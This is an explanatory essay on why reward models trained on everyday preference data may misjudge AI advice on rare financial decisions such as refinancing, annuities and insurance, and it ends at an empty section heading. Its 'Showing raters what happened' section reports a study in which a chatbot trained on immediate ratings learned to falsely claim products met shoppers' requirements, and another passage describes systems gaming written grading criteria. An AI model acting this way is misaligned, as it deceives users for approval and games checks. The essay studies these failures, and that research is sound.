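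Households that were more cautious than others in one choice tended to be more cautious in another when the stakes were similar, but not when the stakes were very different. Differences in wealth and access to credit didn't seem to explain this. So even a household's caution relative to others, which is easier to predict than its exact level of caution, may not carry over from small risks to large ones. The study covers only insurance, and people may misunderstand liability limits more than deductibles, so the result doesn't prove that their underlying preferences change with the stakes. But predicting large choices from small ones would fail in either case.

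### Does caution grow with the stakes?

In 2002, Charles Holt and Susan Laury changed the size of the prizes in a gamble while keeping everything else the same, using both real and imaginary prizes. People became more cautious as the real prizes grew. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* concludes from this that choices with imaginary or small payoffs don't predict choices with larger ones well.

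This is compatible with Rabin's argument, which suggests that people are far too cautious about small sums, because the results depend on what researchers compare the stakes with. Suppose a woman with $400,000 would take a guaranteed $4 over an even chance of $10 or nothing. She gives up a fifth of the average prize to avoid risk, which seems moderate, but her γ, measured against her total wealth, is over 30,000. If she would also take a guaranteed $4,000 over an even chance of $10,000 or nothing, she is still giving up a fifth of the average prize, but her γ is about a thousand times lower, at roughly 32.

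Holt and Laury proposed a utility curve on which relative caution rises with the amount at stake. In principle, an observer could use this curve to correct for the size of a decision. Collier and colleagues tried it on the flood insurance policies they studied, but it didn't seem to reconcile households' deductibles with their much larger coverage limits. A correction that works for laboratory prizes may fail outside the laboratory.

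Measured attitudes to risk can even switch between seeking and avoiding it. In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Khaw, Li and Woodford asked people how much they would pay for the outcome of a lottery. For a given chance of winning, the amount people would pay followed a straight line when plotted against the prize on logarithmic scales. Each doubling of the prize therefore multiplied that amount by the same factor, which could be less than two.

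For example, suppose someone will pay $6 for an even chance of $10, and the amount she will pay rises by a factor of 63 when the prize rises by a factor of 100. She will then pay about $380 for an even chance of $1,000. The first lottery is worth $5 on average and the second $500, so she seems to enjoy risk when the prize is small and avoid it when the prize is large.

Khaw and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that people perceive the lottery imprecisely and adjust their bids as well as they can to allow for that. Their model doesn't need people to have any taste for or against risk. If they are right, an economist who measures someone's risk aversion from small lotteries is partly measuring how clearly that person grasps the numbers, and people may grasp a pension much less clearly than a lottery with one prize. The model fits the data closely, but other explanations might fit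 too, and the sums in the experiment were far smaller than a pension.

The odds matter as well as the stakes. The 2022 draft of *Cognitive Imprecision* confirms Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people tend to avoid risk when a loss is unlikely and seek it when a loss is likely. Someone might risk a parking ticket on a street where wardens are common, and still overpay for insurance against a rare disease. Frequent decisions often involve likely losses, while disaster insurance covers very unlikely ones, so an observer who learns from the frequent decisions could expect people to seek risk when they would in fact avoid it.

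### What carries over

How an experimenter asks about risk also affects the answer. *Perceived Risk Attitudes* (Weber and Milliman, 1997) cites work going back to 1964 in which different methods of measuring risk preference classified people differently. The World Economic Forum's *Risk-taker or risk-averse?* (2014) reports that most people's attitudes vary a good deal from one procedure to another, though their rankings are somewhat correlated. It also warns that someone who is very consistent within one kind of task may not be consistent elsewhere. A long record of similar small choices can therefore give a precise estimate that applies only to choices of that kind.

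A person's errors may carry over from small choices to large ones more reliably than her appetite for risk does. Jørring found a link between paying late fees and missing a good chance to refinance. This suggests that everyday choices could help a bank identify who needs support with a large decision, even if they don't show what that person should choose.

Small choices can also reveal concerns that have little to do with risk. A man who sends his daughter money every month probably cares about her, so before recommending an annuity, an adviser should ask whether he wants to leave her something. The monthly payments don't show how large a bequest he would want if it meant living on less at 90, because he may never have had to make that tradeoff.

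## Why would a reward model trained on everyday interactions misjudge rare decisions?

AI developers train a system on people's judgements of everyday answers, and the system later gets a question about a mortgage. Relying on those judgements for the mortgage is similar to estimating a woman's caution from small bets and using the estimate to choose her pension. An economist who did that would know he was extrapolating, but nothing in the usual training method marks the mortgage question as different.

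### From comparisons to scores

Training a reward model starts with prompts, such as a request for a recipe or for help with a computer program. For each prompt x, a person reads two answers and picks the better one. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the picks. To link scores to picks, developers use the logit choice rule. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, give the standard loss function, which training makes as small as possible:

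L = -(1/N) × Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) - r(x, y⁻))

N is the number of comparisons, y⁺ is the answer the person picked and y⁻ is the one she rejected. σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(-z)) is the logit rule with β set to 1. If the answer she picked scores 2 points higher than the other, the model's probability for her pick is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training narrows the gap between the two scores.

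Developers then use the scores to train the AI system. The system writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, which saves a great deal of effort but means that nobody notices when a score is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training data and on the answers the trained system later writes. It warns that a system may find styles or loopholes that were rare in the comparisons, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

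### What people compare

Most public preference data come from short, ordinary exchanges. *mR3* (2025) describes two widely used collections, HelpSteer3 and the votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a third, taken from Reddit. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a recent training mix.

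| Data | Comparisons | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | about 40,000 | General questions, science and technology, code, several languages |
| Chatbot Arena | about 140,000 | Whatever visitors ask |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice |
| *EnGRICH* training mix | 60,000 | General assistance, maths, code, safety, following instructions, writing |

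Some of these general questions must be about mortgages and pensions, but none of the categories is personal finance. The leading AI companies keep most of their preference data private, and it may include more questions of this kind.

The people who judge the answers usually do so immediately. In the two collections that *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) examines, the user who wrote the prompt rates the candidate answers at each turn of the conversation, before anyone could have acted on them. On Reddit, passing readers vote, and an answer counts as better if it got more votes than one posted earlier. Sometimes there is no human judge. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses an open mix of nearly 800,000 comparisons, over 40% of which come from a collection that OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled.

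Developers also discard some of the feedback they collect. *ResponseRank* (2025) drops texts longer than 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) from the MultiPref dataset and ignores ties, which make up 26% of the remaining annotations. Dropping ties is reasonable when two recipes are equally good, but it also excludes raters who admit they can't tell which pension answer is better. Raters who guess instead are counted as much as experts.

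Developers might not notice if a reward model misjudges rare decisions, because the tests have gaps similar to those in the training data. RewardBench 2, a leading test of reward models, has 1,865 cases in six groups, which *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) lists as factuality, focus, maths, precise instruction following, safety and ties. A reward model could do well on all six without scoring advice about a rare decision such as buying an annuity.

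A reward model can misjudge advice about rare, high-stakes decisions in two ways. It may have been trained on almost no similar cases and extrapolate badly from everyday ones. Or it may have been trained on some, but with people's picks in those cases treated as just as reliable as their picks between recipes. More comparisons about mortgages would reduce the extrapolation but also add more picks of doubtful quality.

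### Stretching a one-dollar lesson

To see how badly extrapolation can go, suppose people make 100,000 comparisons between answers that typically differ by about $1 in how much they would save the user. Each dollar saved adds a fixed weight w to an answer's score, and the observer wants to estimate w.

In the logit rule, a comparison with d dollars at stake adds d² × P(1 - P) to the information about w, where P is the chance that the person picks the money-saving answer. P(1 - P) is never more than 1/4, so all 100,000 comparisons together provide at most 25,000 units of information. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is therefore at least

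1/√25,000 = 0.0063

That is very precise for everyday purposes. An error of 0.0063 changes the predicted share of people who pick the money-saving answer by less than 0.2 percentage points. But when the weight is applied to a refinancing decision worth $11,500, the median net gain that Keys and colleagues found, the error becomes 0.0063 × 11,500, or about 72 units on the logit scale. A difference of 3 units already means odds of 20 to 1.

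The data may not even show whether saving the money counts for or against an answer. This happens if the true weight is less than about two standard errors, which means that saving a dollar raises an answer's chance of being picked from 50% to at most 50.3%. An effect that small seems plausible, because people comparing two answers notice errors and clarity long before they notice a dollar. If they care more about the dollar than that, the estimated weight will have the right sign, but its size will still be uncertain by 73 units. Reducing that uncertainty to 1 unit would take 529 million comparisons of this kind.

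The calculation also assumes that every dollar counts the same. Suppose the true weight is 0.1 per dollar, so the value of saving d dollars is a straight line, but a reward model fits a curve that levels off, 5 × (1 - exp(-d/50)). For a $1 saving, the line gives 0.100 and the curve gives 0.099, a difference much too small for 100,000 comparisons to detect. For $11,500, the line gives 1,150 and the curve gives 5. Rabin's coin toss led to absurd predictions in a similar way.

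Another problem is that qualities found together in answers to everyday questions may not occur together in advice on rare decisions. For a question about boiling an egg, an answer that is easy to follow usually also leaves the user better off. The best advice on refinancing may be to gather several documents and ask three lenders for quotes, which is tedious. If the two qualities always appear together in the training data, the data determine only the sum of the weights the reward model gives them, not the weight of each.

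| Weight on ease, weight on outcome | Everyday answer: easier and better | Refinancing answer: harder but better |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | +2 | -2 |
| 1, 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | +2 | +2 |

All three reward models fit the everyday data perfectly, yet they differ on whether the better refinancing advice gets a higher score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that limited preference data can't separate the true reward from wrong alternatives. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) gives an example of a learned reward failing in unfamiliar conditions. In a simulated world with a road and grass, the reward still worked when only the road or only the grass changed colour, but it could no longer reliably guide the agent when both changed at once.

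Developers usually add regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting accidents in its data. A common version adds (λ/2) × w² to the loss, which shrinks a weight to roughly I/(I + λ) of its unpenalised value, where I is the information the data provide about that weight. With λ = 10, a quality that varies in all 100,000 comparisons keeps almost its full weight. Another quality, such as whether the advice asks about a wish to leave money to children, might vary in only ten of them. Then I is at most 2.5, and the weight shrinks to a fifth or less of its unpenalised value. The reward model would give very little weight to asking that question, simply because it rarely came up.

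### Trusting every pick equally

Adding mortgage questions to the data introduces the other problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the usual method sets β, the choice precision, to 1 for everyone. Training can't correct a wrong value because the logit rule depends only on β multiplied by the difference in how well the answers serve the person. An advantage of 20 units with a β of 0.1 gives the same choice probabilities as an advantage of 2 units with a β of 1. Telling them apart requires a case where the true advantage is already known.

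The table shows what a reward model infers, given unlimited data, when it assumes β = 1 everywhere. In the last row, people also feel a pull of 30 units towards the worse answer, perhaps because it tells them they don't need to do anything.

| Comparison | True advantage of the better answer | True β | Share who pick it | Inferred advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two recipes | 2 | 1 | 88% | 2 |
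| Two mortgage answers | 20 | 0.1 | 88% | 2 |
| Two mortgage answers, with a pull | 20 | 0.1 | 27% | -1 |

With noise alone, the reward model still ranks the two mortgage answers correctly, but it underestimates how much better the good one is. This can reverse the ranking when the worse answer is better in some way that people judge easily. Suppose the worse answer is friendlier, which is worth 3 units, and raters notice friendliness as accurately here as anywhere else. The better advice is worth 20 units more, but the reward model counts that advantage as only 2, so it scores the friendlier answer higher. Training would then push the AI system towards friendlier answers with worse advice.

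Overestimating β does the most damage when data are scarce. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested observers who saw only five pieces of feedback from simulated people. Assuming a β that was too high led to much worse results than assuming one that was too low, because a high β makes a single mistaken choice count heavily against the true preference. If B is better by 4 units and someone picks A, an observer who assumes a β of 0.1 gives that pick a 40% chance under the true preference. At a β of 1 the chance is 1.8%, and at 3 it is about six in a million, so an observer who assumes a β of 3 will abandon the true preference after one bad pick.

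A lower β for mortgages would account for random error, but it wouldn't correct a systematic bias. Horter and colleagues therefore set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimated how likely a known bias was to explain each choice, and training gave less weight to choices that bias probably explained. They tested the method on multiple-choice questions about familiar biases, with simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

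| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Biased picks, β fixed at 1 | 1.8% |
| Biased picks, β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

Fixed values of β below 1 did no better than β = 1. The method worked because the questions had known right answers and the language model could usually detect the bias. For the four kinds of bias that the model detected barely better than by guessing, the gain was one percentage point or less. Detecting a biased choice between two answers about annuities would be harder, since economists disagree about who should buy an annuity.

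### How wrong can a model of choice be?

No model of human choice is exactly right, so researchers have asked how much small errors in the model matter. Much of this work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from what they do in many situations.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an observer with unlimited data can be wrong about β and still rank every course of action correctly, as long as the person's true β is the same in every situation. They also prove that if the observer assumes the logit rule, any other mistake about how the person chooses can make part of the ranking wrong. This can happen, for example, if the person's β is 1 in the supermarket and 0.1 at the bank.

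It is easier for a reward model to learn only which course of action is best. This still requires the person to take the best action more often than any other in each situation, and to take every action occasionally. People who make only random errors in their banking decisions meet this condition, but biased people may not. When a bank offered its borrowers a cheaper loan with no fees, only 16% applied after the first letter, so most kept the more expensive loan at that point.

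Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that the logit rule can't guarantee a small error in the inferred rewards, even when the error about behaviour is tiny. For example, someone who slightly prefers A might pick it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.75%, a difference of only half a percentage point.

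The same paper shows that a mistake about how a person discounts the future, however small, can make the inferred rewards almost unrelated to the true ones. A mistake about what she expects her actions to lead to can do the same. These results are worrying for pensions, since estimates of soldiers' discount rates ranged from 2% to 17%. But they describe the worst case among all possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting which rewards are considered might avoid it. An ordinary reward model also scores one answer at a time and contains no discount rate, so this part of the theory applies less directly to it than to inferring preferences from years of saving.

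Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too construct cases in which a tiny bias causes an enormous error, but only by placing the bias on exactly the actions that the observer happens to see. They consider this unlikely in practice, and prove that a milder result holds under a condition called strong log-concavity:

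average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the average difference between the assumed and actual behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. c measures how sharply each choice narrows down the reward. If the condition holds, a better model of human choice guarantees a tighter limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed. As the researchers made the assumed behaviour more like the players' own, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily. This is encouraging evidence, but the players acted many times a minute and saw their crashes, unlike people choosing a pension.

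The condition also seems unlikely to hold for rare decisions. It requires every choice to provide some information about every part of the reward. Choosing between recipes provides none about how much someone wants to leave to her children, so c is zero and the formula sets no limit on the error.

Even when the condition holds, an error that is tiny in everyday cases can be huge once an observer extrapolates. In the one-dollar comparisons, c is at most 1/4. Suppose people don't care about the dollar but pick the money-saving answer 50.7% of the time because it tends to be slightly shorter. D is then only about 0.0001, but an observer who ignores length will infer a weight of 0.028 per dollar. Over $11,500, that adds up to an error of about 320 units. More comparisons of the same kind would shrink the 73 units of chance error but not this error.

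### Reward models outside their training data

Measured failures are milder than the theoretical worst cases. Le and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of comparisons, using labels from a smaller model, and tested them on other collections meant to capture the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. The ceiling was the accuracy of strong models trained on the original labels. With the simplest method, the reward models fell short of it by an average of 1 percentage point on their own collection and 6.4 points on the others. Poor labels explained only slightly more than 1 point of the 6.4-point gap, so most of it would have remained even with the original labels.

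These collections also differ in their prompts, writing styles and instructions to raters, so we can't tell from the gap how much a new subject matters by itself. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment that changed one thing at a time. A reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when the experimenters replaced some words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3% when they translated the prompts.

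How a reward model extrapolates can also depend on details unrelated to people's preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model that can share the same data, loss function and starting point, and differ only in how they compute the score. One kind tended to generalise worse, particularly on unfamiliar data.

Of the subjects tested, law is the closest to mortgages and pensions, since most people seldom face a legal decision and can't easily judge the advice. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 comparisons on Chinese legal tasks, each checked by people with legal expertise. Random guessing would score 50%. Nine purpose-built reward models scored between 63% and 78%, while Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model prompted to judge, scored 87%.

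The best general models have an advantage in this comparison because they are far larger. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, scored 76%, and a reward model built on it scored 78%. At equal size, training on general preferences seems to have helped a little with law, but not enough to make up for a smaller model's weaker legal ability.

A less accurate reward model doesn't always produce a worse AI system. In tests with deliberately altered inputs, *Reward Auditor* (2025) found no significant link between how much accuracy a reward model lost and how well a system trained on it performed. But Huang and colleagues found a strong link in law. When ten reward models each chose the best of four answers to legal questions, those with higher benchmark scores nearly always chose better answers, though the test used only 100 questions.

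None of these studies compares a reward model's scores for mortgage or annuity advice with what would have served the people who asked. Experiments show that reward models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, and the theorems hold under their own assumptions. The claim that everyday training leads to bad scores for rare decisions is an inference from these two findings. The claim that raters judge such advice noisily or with a bias is also an inference, drawn from how people choose their own loans, health plans and pensions. Judging two written answers might be easier than making those choices, especially if one of the answers explains the arithmetic.

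### What language models already know

The one-dollar calculation assumes a reward model that starts with no knowledge of money. Real ones start as language models trained on a great deal of text about mortgages, and they don't need 529 million comparisons to learn that $11,500 matters more than a tidy layout. This is the best reason to doubt that everyday training must produce absurd scores for rare decisions, and both the legal results and experiments by Le and colleagues support it. Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the original language model's internal representations, which reduced the average gap on unfamiliar collections from 6.4 points to 5.5. Regularisation can therefore help with rare cases if it pulls the model towards useful knowledge instead of towards zero.

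But a language model learns about mortgages from what people have written, and popular advice can be wrong, as it was in the finance books that left out the value of waiting to refinance. A model also can't work out from how annuities work how much a particular woman minds running short of money at ninety.

Developers can put some of the missing considerations into written principles, such as a rule that advice on refinancing must count savings over the years the borrower expects to stay in the home. They can also pay experts to write grading criteria. *PRBench* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, contains 1,100 finance and law tasks written by experts, with 19,356 criteria for the answers. A good criterion doesn't depend on what a hurried rater notices, so it addresses both problems.

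Experts often disagree, however. In *AgenticFinBench* (2026), senior financial experts compared pairs of answers to real requests without knowing which AI system had written them. Two experts gave the same verdict on about 71% of randomly chosen pairs. Some of that disagreement may be reasonable, since two good advisers can weigh risk differently, but a reward model trained on one adviser's verdicts would reflect that adviser's view.

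AI systems can also learn to satisfy written criteria without giving better answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a system on medical criteria and tracked its performance on a different set of health questions. At first, both the criteria score and the study's measure of true quality rose. The quality measure then peaked at 31% and fell to about 28%, while the criteria score kept rising to 72%.

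The remaining option is to collect comparisons about the rare decisions themselves. By the earlier arithmetic, information grows with the square of the stakes, so as few as 529 comparisons with $1,000 at stake could provide as much information as 529 million with $1 at stake. Specialist collections of about that size already exist. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) introduced one with 359 training pairs on European financial regulation.

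Results with specialist data are mixed. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 39,000 legal comparisons. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 79% with one training method and fell to 73% with another. Showing the untrained model a correct reference answer raised accuracy to 82%, but no such answer exists for decisions like whether to buy an annuity. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) had more success with a reward designed for finance. The resulting system ranked first both with an AI judge and in a statistical estimate of how much the advice would raise gross profit. The two measures ranked the other systems differently, so a higher rating from the judge does not always mean a higher estimated profit.

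Mistakes in a small specialist collection can also spread to other subjects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) fine-tuned a reward model on 1,000 comparisons that favoured harmful financial advice. The model then scored the harmful answer higher in 95% of pairs on subjects outside finance, such as medicine, law and home safety. Those comparisons were deliberately bad, and ordinary human error would be far less consistent. But the efficiency of high-stakes comparisons depends on people picking the answer that serves them better. If most of the 529 raters would have thrown away the bank's letter, the reward model will learn to recommend throwing it away.

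## Can users tell good AI advice on these decisions from bad?

People who misjudge their own mortgages may also misjudge advice about mortgages. Developers can train AI systems on users' ratings, so if users rate bad advice highly, training will lead the systems to give more of it to other people too.

### Rated within minutes

A user who asks a chatbot about a 30-year loan can rate the answer within minutes, but she may not learn for years, if ever, how good it was. Her rating can only reflect what she expects to happen, and the answer has just shaped her expectations.

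Suppose a borrower will move in two years, and refinancing would save her $160 a month but cost $4,500 in fees. Ignoring tax and interest, she would save $3,840 before moving and end up $660 worse off.

| Answer | What she expects when she rates it | What happens if she follows it |
|---|---|---|
| "Refinance and save $160 a month" | A gain of $3,840 | A loss of $660 |
| "Keep your loan, because the fees would exceed the savings" | No change | No change |

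She will probably give the first answer the higher rating. A system trained on many such ratings would learn to leave out the fees.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two averages. U is how well things turn out for the user.

foresight value = average of U over the outcomes she believes are likely

hindsight value = average of U over the outcomes in a forecast that the answer can't influence

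An AI system can raise the foresight value by giving better advice or just by making the user more optimistic, but optimism alone doesn't raise the hindsight value. As far as Liang and colleagues know, companies that train shopping assistants and similar chatbots on user feedback ask for it immediately, so they measure the foresight value.

Developers could wait for real results, but by the time the borrower has moved they will probably have replaced the model several times.

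### A cheerful adviser

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested whether people notice how good an AI adviser is. They recruited 64 people at a university and gave each a short description of an investor to play, such as a cautious man who wants steady dividends. Each participant answered the adviser's questions about what the investor wanted, discussed four shares with it, and ranked them. A financial expert had already scored the shares by how many of the investor's preferences each one met. All the advisers ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small model now well out of date.

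About half the participants compared an adviser that used their answers with one that ignored them. The others compared two advisers that both used their answers, one with an extroverted personality and one with a conscientious one. In the table, a correlation of 1 means participants ranked the shares exactly as the expert did, and 0 means their rankings had no relation to the expert's.

| Adviser | Correlation with expert's ranking | Satisfaction (out of 7) | Willingness to use it (out of 7) |
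|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored the answers | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Used the answers | 0.31 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.6 | 5.5 |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly in either comparison. Participants were significantly more willing to use the extroverted adviser, although they did a worse job of ranking the shares after talking to it. The extroverted adviser tended to stress a share's attractions and pass over serious drawbacks.

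The lower score of the extroverted adviser could easily be due to chance. Random rankings of only four shares give correlations with a standard deviation of 0.58, so an average over 30 people has a typical error of about 0.1. The evidence is better for the adviser that used people's answers. When it had correctly identified most of what the investor wanted, the correlation was 0.48, significantly above 0.11, yet average satisfaction was only 5.8, compared with 5.4 for the adviser that didn't use the answers. When it had identified the investor's preferences wrongly, the correlation was -0.23, so these participants leaned towards the wrong shares. Some of them had confused basic terms such as growth and value stocks, which may have distorted both the preferences the adviser recorded and their own rankings.

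### Showing raters what happened

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on immediate ratings. In their simulated shop, the chatbot knew the price and features of three products, and a shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, had to ask it about them. A larger language model played the shoppers and gave the ratings during training. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored -1. One who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

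One version of the chatbot learned from ratings that shoppers gave before they knew how their purchase had turned out. During training, its ratings rose while the shoppers' scores fell below zero. It had learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Another version learned from hindsight feedback, which shoppers gave after seeing a simulated result of their purchase. The result didn't depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so exaggerating didn't help its ratings, and both ratings and scores rose.

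Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one of the two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first chatbot would on average have done better by buying nothing, but they initially rated it as highly as the other group rated the hindsight-trained chatbot. Users of the hindsight-trained chatbot who had done better tended to give higher immediate ratings, but there was no significant link between outcomes and ratings for the first chatbot. So people may be able to judge advice reasonably well until a system has learned to win their approval. If so, a developer who checks before training that ratings track quality can't assume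 that they still will afterwards.

### From televisions to mortgages

A shopper finds out whether a television has 8K resolution as soon as it arrives, but a borrower has several conflicting aims, and the result depends on interest rates, her income and when she moves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with many stages will need more elaborate simulations.

Luck can also mislead raters. The woman with $400,000 who has a 1% yearly chance of losing her $300,000 house should pay $3,900 a year to insure it. If raters see one simulated year, 99% of them will see her pay $3,900 and get nothing back. If each rater prefers whichever advice turned out better, a reward model that uses the logit rule will score the advice to go uninsured 4.6 points higher, because 4.6 is the natural log of 99-to-1 odds. Training would then teach the system to tell people not to insure their houses. Showing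 raters thirty simulated years would help, but 74% of them would still not see her lose the house.

Raters might realise that the woman had only been lucky, but then they would be relying on the same judgement they would have used without hindsight. It would be better to show each rater a hundred possible years together, including the one in which she loses her house, though the rater would still have to decide how much that year matters.

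### What current systems advise

Users' ratings are weak evidence of how good the advice is, so other tests are needed. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, then simulated 1,000 people who followed the answers every year from age 22. Which?, a British consumer group, asked free chatbots common money questions in 2026. The University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test with fictional households. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems' mortgage work for lenders, and Columbia DAPLab's *MortarBench* (2026) lists results by model.

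| Test | Systems | Questions | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choukhmane and colleagues | GPT-5.2, with checks on Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra | Spending and investing, in requests from 952 people | An economic model of lifetime saving | Closer to the model than people's own behaviour, but over-cautious in retirement |
| Which? | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews | 15, including mortgages, pensions and insurance | Marks from its own experts | Average accuracy marks of 58% to 67% |
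| University of Georgia | Seven chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Emergency savings, investing, pension withdrawals | Traditional financial planning | Sound overall, but inconsistent between chatbots |
| Columbia DAPLab | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Checks on mortgage applicants' files | Exact match with the right answer | Wrong in 23%, 23% and 49% of cases |

None of these tests covers whether a particular borrower should refinance or a particular retiree should buy an annuity. The lender's task is to check things like whether payroll deposits match an employer's records, and doing that well is little evidence that the same model would advise a borrower well.

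Choukhmane and colleagues give the best evidence on whether AI advice corrects common mistakes, and much of it is favourable. A third of the people they surveyed owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, nearly everyone who followed the advice came to own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and almost everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30.

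The advice repeated other mistakes. It mostly left existing investments alone as markets moved, with about twice the inertia earlier research had found in real households. People who followed it cut their spending by about half after losing a job, even when they had enough savings to avoid that.

It was also very cautious about retirement. More than 98% of the withdrawals it recommended were 4% of the pot a year or less, while the economic model's withdrawals were almost never that low. All seven chatbots in the Georgia test told a 67-year-old to withdraw 4%, a popular rule among financial planners. A retiree who withdraws 4% of what remains each year, while the rest grows by 3%, will have about three-quarters of her money left after 25 years. That could suit someone who wants to leave a bequest or fears large care bills, but respondents rarely mentioned bequests. For the British savers who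 take more than 8% a year, the same advice might prevent a serious mistake.

Some of these faults came from what people wrote. They described their finances in 43 words on average, while a detailed request written by the researchers got less formulaic advice and steadier spending. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a similar gap in medicine. Older models such as GPT-4o identified 95% of conditions when researchers gave them the full description, but less than 35% when ordinary people described the symptoms in conversation.

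The Which? figures are average marks, so 67% doesn't mean that a third of the answers were wrong. The chatbots did well on equity release, a rare, high-stakes decision in which older homeowners take money out of their homes. Users would discover some of the chatbots' mistakes much sooner than others. ChatGPT directed people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists, as anyone who tried to contact it would discover. ChatGPT and Gemini also said that travel insurers look back 60 to 180 days for medical conditions, but British insurers generally ask about at least two to five years. A traveller who relied on that advice might not find out it was wrong until the insurer refused her claim. Google objected that 15 questions were too few, and OpenAI said that its own tests of ChatGPT with search switched on gave different results.

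Evidence on choosing insurance is weaker. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) found that GPT-4, long since superseded, matched the profiles of different decision-makers with 89% accuracy, about the same as a purpose-built system. Kiplinger's *Google's AI Overview Is Wrong About Life Insurance 57% of the Time* reports a study by Choice Mutual, which sells life insurance and so has an interest in the result.

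### When one answer changes the portfolio

An AI adviser can also go wrong by taking what people say about themselves too literally. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. The second time, 41% gave a different answer. The researchers described 800 of them to seven current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and asked how much of their money should be in shares. They changed only the answer about risk.

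When that answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the same request moved it by no more than about 4 points. Some people's attitudes may really have changed during the financial crisis, but the advice moved about as much when it was based on answers from another study, which people gave six months apart with no crisis in between.

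Bakshi and colleagues calculate how far one answer should shift an adviser's estimate of someone's attitude:

λ = (ρ - R²) / (1 - R²) = (0.47 - 0.21) / (1 - 0.21) = 0.33

ρ is the correlation between the two answers, and R² is the share of the variation that other facts, such as age and wealth, predict. If a person's answer moves by one level, the adviser should move its estimate by only a third of a level. Most of the models instead responded as strongly as when the researchers told them that the answer was very reliable. The reward models that give everyone the same choice precision make a similar mistake. A client can't detect it, because she sees only the advice that follows from the answer she gave.

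Warning the models that answers were unreliable made some models' advice more consistent, but the models then told clients who had refused all risk to put 22% in shares instead of 4%. Asking the client to confirm her answer worked better. In a scripted test, this cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when she corrected herself, and the models still responded when she confirmed a real change. However, a real client might not know what she wants, as the scripted client did.

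### Who asks, and who follows the advice

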